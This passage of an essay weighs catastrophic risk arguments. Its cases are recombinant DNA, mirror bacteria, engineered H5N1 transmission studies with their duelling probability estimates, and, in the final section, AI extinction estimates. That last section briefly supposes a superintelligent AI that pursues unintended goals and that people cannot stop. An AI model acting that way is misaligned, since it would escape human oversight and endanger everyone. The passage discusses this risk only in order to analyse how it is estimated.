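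The risk experiments also had limited influence on the rules. The NIH announced the main relaxation in December 1978, before the study by Israel and colleagues appeared in March 1979. That decision relied heavily on a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen. After 1978 the NIH revised the rules about every three months, and Talbot credits risk experiments with only part of the scientific support for those changes.

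The Falmouth agreement is awkward for Taleb and colleagues, who argue that biological expertise is no substitute for understanding probability, just as nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette. The first rules lacked specialised biological knowledge. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The odds at roulette are known in advance, but the odds of an epidemic were in dispute, and people who studied gut bacteria had the relevant evidence.

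By 1983 laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated harm. If all clones were alike, a million harmless ones would put an upper bound of about three in a million on the risk of harm per clone, by the rule of three. But clones differ, so the record is weak evidence about an unusual one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that a congressional assessment in 1981 drew a similar distinction. The assessment found the early fears largely ill-founded but stopped short of calling the techniques "totally without risk".

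The pause was not necessarily a mistake, because a decision can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that Asilomar and the rules delayed the field by two or three years at most. He thinks the caution was prudent because people in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm. Even so, a delay of that length is a real loss when the products include human insulin and growth hormone.

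### Mirror life

The second case is the mirror organism, which does not exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so only a laboratory could produce one.

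This means that, unlike with colliders, there is no natural experiment to draw on. Some biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs. In December 2024, 38 scientists estimated in *Science* that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and argued that nobody should acquire it (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

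They reason from the fact that living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems might fail to notice mirror bacteria or to respond properly, and bacteria entering the body through small breaks in the skin or gut could then multiply unchecked. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might not be able to eat them. The bacteria might therefore spread through soil, water and living hosts. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Such a catastrophe would kill a large share of humanity, and possibly everyone.

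Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" the scenario, but they give no probability for it. Like the strangelet scenario, it requires several conditions to hold together. The bacteria would have to find enough food outside the laboratory, escape immune defences and survive in competition with ordinary microbes. Jaffe and colleagues had reasons to doubt each condition in the strangelet scenario, but Adamala and colleagues have reasons to think each of theirs is plausible. There is also some experimental support, since mirror proteins resist the breakdown that normally helps the immune system to recognise an invader, and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

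The warning carries some extra weight because of who signed it. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had previously worked towards making mirror cells. Others in the group had also had this long-term goal, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. Johnson worried about experts who have careers invested in an experiment, but here some experts with that kind of stake argued against the work. Still, the signatories are not a representative sample of the field, because scientists who looked at the evidence and remained unconvinced would have had no reason to sign.

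Adamala and colleagues set a standard close to strong precaution. They argue that nobody should create mirror life, and funders should not pay for attempts, unless "compelling evidence" emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They apply this even to mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards, because laboratory accidents happen, organisms evolve, and other people could copy the work without the safeguards. They also want some control over the most important precursors. But they recommend no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, including possible drugs, and want most work on building ordinary cells from scratch to continue.

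One does not need an infinite cost to reach their conclusion, because they expect the benefits to be small. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Suppose that the bacteria would nevertheless save 1,000 lives that nothing else could save, and that the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people. Counting only lives, Jeffrey's rule would allow the work if the probability of that outcome were below

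1,000 / (8 × 10⁹ + 1,000) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in eight million. Nobody has a safety argument for mirror bacteria that could support such a low figure. The same calculation would be much less decisive for a technology that might save millions of people.

### Objections and responses since 2024

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records doubts that several scientists raised at a workshop, including that natural barriers may limit progress towards a mirror organism that can reproduce itself, and that it is premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Speakers also mentioned the large uncertainty about mirror biology and the need for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk. These were individual opinions that the academies did not endorse.

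The point about barriers concerns whether anyone could make mirror bacteria, not whether they would be dangerous. If the barriers turn out to be insurmountable, a ban on making the bacteria would do almost no harm, but restrictions on precursors could hinder useful chemistry to prevent an organism that nobody can build. The objection that measures are premature is therefore stronger against those restrictions than against the ban. Uncertainty is harder to assess because both sides use it. People who accept strong precaution see it as a reason to delay the work, while others see it as a reason to delay regulation.

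Scientific bodies have mostly responded with meetings and recommendations. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists events at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the warning organise discussions. In March 2026, according to Ecoticias, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to develop rules and clarify which steps nobody should take. RAND, an American policy research institute, recommends in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States work with China in particular, because an agreement limited to allies might provoke a race.

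None of this amounts to a binding international ban. For now, restraint depends largely on scientists choosing not to do the work. The Biologist reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. That makes restraint easier than in 1974, when Berg's committee asked scientists to stop experiments they could already do.

### When the test is the danger

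Biologists could test the fear about recombinant DNA because they could run a smaller version of the feared event. They could use a mouse virus instead of a human one and check a few caged animals for infection. A bad result would have been alarming, but it probably would not have harmed anyone outside the laboratory.

Mirror bacteria have no such stand-in. The most direct way to learn whether they would escape immune defences and spread through the environment is to make some and expose living things to them. If the fear is right, an escape during the test could cause the catastrophe. Even a contained test would show other people how to make mirror bacteria. A harmless result for one weak strain would also not show that a tougher one was safe, which was the complaint about the polyoma experiments.

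Researchers can gather some useful evidence without making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems react to separate mirror molecules, which they say requires neither the bacteria nor their key precursors. The worst scenario requires several conditions to hold, so strong evidence against any one of them would greatly reduce the danger. For example, if immune systems coped well with many kinds of mirror molecules, widespread human infection would look much less likely, though the bacteria might still damage ecosystems. Somebody would then have to judge how well results from separate molecules predict the behaviour of a whole living bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues do not specify how much doubt about this would be compatible with "compelling evidence".

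## Whether expert judgement can be trusted: the dispute over engineered flu viruses

Deciding how far results from separate mirror molecules apply to a living bacterium takes informed judgement, which rests on an expert's knowledge and experience and does not follow fully from stated premises. Most safety arguments depend on such judgement somewhere. Jaffe and colleagues judged that iron was a reasonable stand-in for gold, and Konopinski's group judged that it had picked the most dangerous nuclear reaction. Psychologists have studied when such judgements turn out to be right. Virology is a test case because virologists have published estimates of the same risk that differ by a factor of millions.

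### When experience makes judgement reliable

Daniel Kahneman became known for documenting errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions faster than they can explain them. The two psychologists worked together to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learn these regularities only from immediate and accurate feedback.

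Chess players meet both conditions, since the same patterns recur and a bad move soon loses them a piece. Someone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe has neither recurring patterns nor quick feedback to learn from. If the estimate is one in a million and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the right figure was one in a thousand or zero.

Even experts who do get feedback tend to overrate their own accuracy. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 16 higher. Bailey later found the same pattern in a much larger collection of measurements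 from several sciences.

Discussion between experts does not necessarily resolve their disagreements. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They exchanged arguments for four months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but the two groups barely moved towards each other. At the end, the median expert on engineered diseases gave a 3 per cent chance that such a disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8 per cent. For human extinction from the same cause, the figures were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

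By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and neither group had been clearly more accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. These results are weak evidence of which group is right about extinction. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and the experts have never seen an engineered pandemic.

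### Ferrets

The dispute over engineered flu is unusually useful because both sides showed how they reached their numbers. It concerns H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to cause a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis for the US government, quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

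The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended that the journals leave out some details. The board reversed itself in March 2012, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, but split 12 to 6 on the other. Experts who had studied the same manuscript disagreed about whether it was too dangerous to publish.

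In 2014 leading American government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until there was a quantitative, objective assessment of the risks. Another, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research "can be performed safely" but that its risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately. The second claim makes the first harder to support. In October the government stopped new funding for some of the work while it reviewed the risks and benefits.

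### The critics' estimate

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), their paper, gives an illustrative calculation. American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous microbes had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.

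They then needed the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, had simulated such an escape, and Lipsitch and Inglesby read the result as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wide spread. Simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two stages gives

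0.002 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴ and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 10⁻³,

or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. In a population of seven billion, that means between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (Their article gives the lower figure as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since that does not follow from their inputs or fit their later totals.) Only the upper part of this range counts as a catastrophe in the sense of killing a large share of humanity, and none of it amounts to extinction. They estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

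Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why these numbers might be too high or too low. Most flu laboratories of this kind have better protection than ordinary level 3 laboratories, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels, because nobody had published separate figures. Counting only the level 3 laboratories would raise the infection rate. Other countries might also have weaker safeguards than the United States.

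### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) replied that average accident rates were a poor guide to the risk in his own laboratory. He used the same American records but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. The records covered about 70,000 worker-years, so he put the rate of viral infection at less than 1 in 70,000 per worker-year. He then lowered this estimate for each safeguard in his Rotterdam laboratory. The table uses the upper end of his range.

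| Step | Multiply by | Basis | Running figure per worker-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | – | Accident reports | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training, working in pairs | 1/10 | Assumed | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination of staff | 0.35 | Measured: vaccines about 65% effective in healthy adults | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 0.2 | Measured: early treatment about 80% effective | 10⁻⁷ |
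| Chance that an infection spreads | 0.6 | Critics' models | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 1/100 | Assumed, with studies cited in support | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quarantine | 1/100 | Assumed, from a drop in contacts from about 100 to one or none | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 1/2 | Assumed, after tests in ferrets | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier's estimate of the yearly probability is 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or once in 33 billion years. He called this "negligible", pointing out that the Earth is only about five billion years old. His estimate is for an infection that a worker passes on to someone else, and most of these might never become a pandemic.

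The two measured factors cut the risk by a factor of about 14, and the four assumed ones cut it by a factor of 200,000. Without the assumed factors, the same calculation gives a risk of about six in a million a year, or once in 170,000 years. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore comes from numbers that Fouchier chose. For the first of them, he wrote that nobody had an exact figure for how well each safety measure works and that he was assuming "at least a factor of 10".

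Fouchier's result is more than three million times lower than the bottom of the critics' range. Either he or they must be very badly wrong, at least about his laboratory. Both sides have relevant qualifications. Fouchier had run such a laboratory for years, and the critics are specialists in epidemics and health security.

### The reply

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, went through the same steps and objected to nearly all of them. On the first, they pointed out that zero infections in 70,000 worker-years gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3 in 70,000 by the rule of three, not 1 in 70,000. The total also includes people who worked with bacteria or at other safety levels. Nobody has published the share that was work with viruses at level 3, but if it was a tenth, the bound would be 3 in 7,000, which is 30 times Fouchier's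 starting point.

They called the factor of 10 for containment arbitrary, though they accepted that a better-protected laboratory deserved some credit. They also thought Fouchier had counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the workers in the accident records already had such protection and some had been infected anyway. They estimated from clinical studies that treatment reduces the amount of virus a worker gives off by a factor of 5 to 8, rather than 100.

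Their most important objection was that several of the safeguards fail together. A laboratory can give drugs and impose quarantine only if somebody notices the exposure, and in most recorded laboratory infections nobody could identify the cause. Fouchier's factors for drugs and quarantine multiply to 1/500. Suppose, as an invented example, that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and that drugs and quarantine then do nothing. The combined factor becomes

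0.9 × 1/500 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10,

about 50 times weaker. Improving the quarantine would hardly change this, since almost all of the remaining risk comes from the infections that nobody notices. The theoretical argument about strangelets had a similar weakness.

An accident might also happen in a laboratory that receives material from a high-containment one. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless. The sealed cabinets and trained staff of the laboratory that sends such material do not protect people in the laboratory that receives it.

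Fouchier repeatedly described his estimates as conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby thought they were the opposite. A conservative calculation uses premises worse than reality, as the calculation about igniting the atmosphere did. Where Fouchier had no data, he used favourable round numbers for the benefits of his safeguards. These numbers may understate the true benefits, as he believed, but readers have no way to check.

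That April, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the flu strains laboratories study, and that safety measures cannot stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus. He did not redo his calculation. He also replied, reasonably, that the CDC incidents had not infected anyone and that his critics had still not said how much credit his safeguards should get.

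One can attempt this with the critics' numbers, starting from their infection rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. If one accepts Fouchier's factor of 10 for containment and assumes that treating workers makes spread 5 to 8 times less likely, the risk per laboratory-year is between about one in 800,000 and one in 40,000. That is well below the critics' published range, which suggests that their figures overstate the danger from a laboratory as good as Fouchier's. But the risk is still at least 40,000 times his estimate.

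### A small chance that the lower figure is wrong

Suppose that somebody finds Fouchier's argument very convincing and is 99 per cent sure that he is right. They give the remaining 1 per cent to the lowest of the critics' figures, 10⁻⁴ a year. The formula of Ord and colleagues, which weights each probability by the chance that the argument behind it is sound, gives

0.99 × 3 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶ a year.

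This total is some 30,000 times Fouchier's figure, and his estimate contributes almost nothing to it. For the total to be as low as even twice his figure, the chance that the critics are right would have to be less than about one in three million. No one could reasonably be that confident about a calculation with four assumed factors.

The same arithmetic would let a crank dominate the average by naming a very high probability, so the source of the critics' figure matters. They derived it from recorded infections and published simulations, and Fouchier accepted several of their corrections to his own work. Their estimate could easily be ten times too high. Even if it is divided by a hundred and then given only a 1 per cent chance of being right, it still adds 10⁻⁸ a year to the average, more than 300 times Fouchier's figure.

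Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington made a related point. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's one-in-a-million chance per year of any infection at one laboratory and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03 per cent.

Klotz then assumed that one infection in ten would start a pandemic that would kill 140 million people. The result is about 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He thought no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

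Fouchier objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz gave no reason to reject Fouchier's much lower estimate for onward spread. The second objection is stronger, because replacing the one-in-ten chance of spread with Fouchier's figure cuts expected deaths for the whole programme to around one. The dispute therefore depends mostly on what happens after a worker catches the virus. Fouchier relied on quarantine and reduced shedding to limit spread at that stage, but his laboratory had no infections to learn from.

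### Clean records and the flu of 1977

As further evidence of safety, Fouchier noted that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, and that he knew of no recorded release in more than a century of flu research. But the transmission studies involved only about six laboratories, or about 60 laboratory-years. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the risk of infection per laboratory-year. Even if the critics' estimate of 0.2 per cent were exactly right, there would still have been an 89 per cent chance of seeing no infections, so the record doesn't show which side is right.

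A lack of recorded laboratory infections may also mean that nobody checked for them. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* describes one case in which researchers checked laboratory workers who had been near an old pandemic strain. They found no infections, which suggests that the risk was low, but they had tested few people and concluded that the true risk was "unknown".

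The record is worse for other viruses. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to highly dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Decroly, Berche and colleagues (2026), in *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices*, report that the SARS virus escaped several times from level 3 laboratories and once from a level 4 laboratory, and started local clusters of infection. Few people died in these outbreaks, but they show that a respiratory virus can leave a certified laboratory and spread.

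The most contested case is the 1977 flu, an H1N1 strain that spread around the world and closely resembled viruses from the 1950s. A virus circulating naturally for two decades would have changed much more, so this one had probably been kept frozen. Lipsitch and Galvani, in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, think a laboratory accident is the most likely explanation and say that some defenders of such experiments agree. They were responding to Fouchier's claim that "scientific research has never triggered a virus pandemic".

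Fouchier later took a more careful position. Scientists were testing flu strains on people in 1977, often with little containment, and nobody knows what happened. He argued that we cannot conclude that the virus escaped from a laboratory with modern protection. He is right, and the episode is poor evidence about the safety of his sealed cabinets. But if research of any kind was responsible, it caused one of the five flu pandemics since 1918, and "never" is wrong. The people running vaccine trials and laboratories in the 1970s presumably also thought their precautions were adequate.

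### Natural pandemics and the value of the research

Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century, and Fouchier argued that the next one is "orders of magnitude" more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. His figures clearly support this. On the critics' figures, six laboratories would add 0.06 to 0.6 per cent a year to a natural risk of about 3.3 per cent, so nature would still be the larger threat, but not always by orders of magnitude.

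As with the asteroid test for colliders, a large natural risk does not by itself excuse a smaller artificial one. The natural risk still matters here because flu research might reduce it, whereas collider research does nothing about asteroids. If these experiments prevented one natural pandemic in a hundred, they would lower the annual risk of a pandemic by about 0.03 percentage points. That could outweigh the danger from a few well-run laboratories if natural and laboratory-caused pandemics were equally deadly.

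The critics doubt there is any such benefit. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that the effect of a mutation depends heavily on the rest of the virus, so a change that matters in a laboratory strain may have no effect in a wild one. One mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign was missing from the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. They also argue that the benefits of the experiments should be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, such as in developing vaccines that work against many strains.

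Defenders of the work disagree. CDC virologists have used markers from the ferret experiments to judge which bird viruses to worry about. Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall, in *The Silver Lining in Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*, argue that the experiments produced important information unavailable elsewhere. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), however, concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had yet to materialise five years after the experiments were published.

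Lipsitch and Inglesby found a tension in Fouchier's defence. He argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread poorly in people, which reduces the risk. But health officials can use the results as a warning only if they predict what happens in people. If one ferret strain in four were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by a factor of four, which is modest by the standards of this dispute, but officials who relied on the results would raise a false alarm three times out of four. Fouchier had partly anticipated this objection in his first letter, where he argued that ferrets can still teach researchers basic biology even if the results need careful checking before they are applied to people. This fairly defends the experiments as basic science, but it supports only much weaker claims about preventing the next pandemic.

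### The apocalyptic fallacy

Arturo Casadevall, Don Howard and Michael Imperiale thought the critics were winning by frightening people. Technology Liberation Front's *Regarding the Use of Apocalyptic Rhetoric in Policy Debates* (2014) reprints the end of their essay on the subject. They agreed that the risk of an experiment causing a deadly epidemic "is not zero", but objected that the prospect of infinite suffering, however improbable, can overwhelm any benefit, and that people can use it to stop any invention. They called this the "apocalyptic fallacy". In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard later made the same objection to fears about AI.

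The fallacy is real, and Taleb and colleagues come close to it when they assign infinite harm to ruin. Lipsitch and Inglesby do not commit it, because their death tolls are finite and multiplying them by a small enough probability gives a small number. With Fouchier's probability of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, even 1.6 billion deaths amount to about one expected death every 20 years, which hardly anyone would consider a reason to stop useful research. The potential toll outweighs the benefits only if the probability is much higher than he says, and the two sides were arguing about that probability. Casadevall and his colleagues limited the charge to claims made without evidence, theory or "objective numbers", and the critics had offered all three.

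Their appeal to experience is also weak. They reminded readers that the Large Hadron Collider had run and "we are still here", but we would almost certainly still be here even if running it had carried a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe.

Fouchier added that the critics' scenarios went far beyond the worst pandemics on record. He was right about the figure of 1.6 billion deaths, more than a fifth of humanity, but not about the 140 million in Klotz's example, 2 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 flu killed a larger share, more than 50 million people when fewer than two billion were alive.

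The highest figures depend on H5N1 remaining as deadly after it adapts to spread through the air. Fouchier expected it to be much milder and noted that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. But only six had caught it that way, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that no deaths among six is compatible with a death rate of up to 46 per cent.

### The Gryphon assessment

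The US government's review was supposed to settle some of this with an independent assessment. The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to estimate the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) that the firm could offer only a measure of relative risk because too much of the necessary data did not exist.

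They found that human error was the main source of risk. In one of their scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they could find only one study that directly measured human error in a biological setting, a survey of bites to veterinary technicians. For the rest, they borrowed error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents in high-containment laboratories, and apparently no count of those laboratories.

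Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, nevertheless take from Gryphon's report an estimate of a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Dividing this among the roughly 15 laboratories that Klotz counted under the funding pause gives between about one in 750,000 and one in 15,000 per laboratory-year. That is below the critics' range, at least 40,000 times Fouchier's figure, and close to the result of combining the critics' numbers with some of his safeguards. The agreement may be partly luck, given how little data Gryphon had, but it is hard to see how better data could support Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years.

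Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated the risk of extinction. They multiplied the American figure by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. This gives an annual probability of between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷. They admit that the 1 in 10,000 is "somewhat arbitrary". As with Fouchier's factors, the result depends largely on a number that somebody had to choose, although here nobody has offered the result as proof of safety.

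### American policy

The US government never adopted a maximum acceptable risk. In 2013 its health department set seven conditions for funding research that might make H5N1 spread between mammals. Three of them were that the virus could arise naturally, that no safer method could answer the same question, and that the laboratory could manage the dangers. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each project, partly because the agency might have a stake in the decision. A broader version of these rules replaced the funding pause in December 2017.

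The White House issued another policy in May 2024. Epstein criticises it for dropping the requirement that the virus be one that could arise naturally. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, studying it mainly protects people from a danger the research creates. Like its predecessors, the policy covered only government-funded work, so a private company could ignore it.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, suspended such funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules. It also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money. While the suspension lasts, the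 burden of proof is on the researchers, but the order does not specify how low the risk must be for funding to resume, so officials will still need somebody's judgement about that.

Covid, whose origin remains disputed, has not resolved the argument either. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought the pandemic supported some arguments on each side and undermined others. The pandemic showed how much damage a new respiratory virus can do, which is a reason both to study such viruses and to be careful about making them.

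### What virologists' experience supports

Virologists get quick and reliable feedback on many things that matter to safety, such as whether a cabinet holds its pressure, which tasks people find awkward and whether a vaccine has raised a colleague's antibodies. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, their judgement on these questions can be trusted. People without Fouchier's experience should believe him when he says that his laboratory is safer than an ordinary level 3 laboratory, as his critics did.

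A virologist cannot tell from experience how much safer the laboratory is, whether three times or 300 times, because no virologist has seen enough infections in comparable laboratories. Nor has anyone seen enough infected workers go into quarantine to know that it reduces the chance of an outbreak a hundredfold. What happens outside the laboratory is a question for epidemiologists, who have watched outbreaks begin, but never one with a virus like this.

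Fouchier disclosed that he received funding for this research and held a related patent. These interests are a reason to have his assumptions checked independently, but they do not make the assumptions wrong. The critics had also taken public positions. Selgelid found that writers on the subject broadly agreed that decisions need more openness and more people from outside the field, since a pandemic would affect everyone.

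Better records would help more than a better choice of experts. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. American regulators then set up a system for reporting errors without blame, and the accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Ritterson and Casagrande, who want a similar system for laboratories, claim only a correlation between the reporting system and the fall in accidents. In 2026, Decroly and colleagues were still calling for a secure way to share reports of laboratory accidents and near misses.

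Near misses are common enough that a few years of honest reports from many laboratories could show whether sealed cabinets cut exposures tenfold. But a record without infections could not realistically confirm, on its own, Fouchier's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of an infection per year, because by the rule of three that would take three million laboratory-years.

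## Whether AI catastrophe can be dismissed for lack of evidence

Both sides in the flu dispute could draw on accident records, simulated outbreaks and past pandemics. People who argue about whether AI could kill everyone have very little comparable evidence. No settled theory describes how a system far more capable than people would behave, so nobody can calculate a margin of safety as physicists did for RHIC. No such system has occurred naturally, so there is no equivalent of the evidence from the Moon and old stars. The obvious test, building one and watching what it does, might itself cause the catastrophe, as building mirror bacteria might.

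Many who fear an AI catastrophe are worried about superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. If a company builds it and it pursues goals that nobody intended, people may be unable to stop it. Insiders call their estimates of the danger "p(doom)", and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, says 10 to 20 per cent, but adds that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, says only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not be estimating the same thing, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

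### Three ways to justify a number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of these probability estimates. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and they see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

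One way to estimate a risk is to look at past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate whether somebody will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

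Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a trusted model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. AI has no such model. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. This method is far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of it once such AI existed.

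That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. The forecasters' written reasons were much like anyone else's speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

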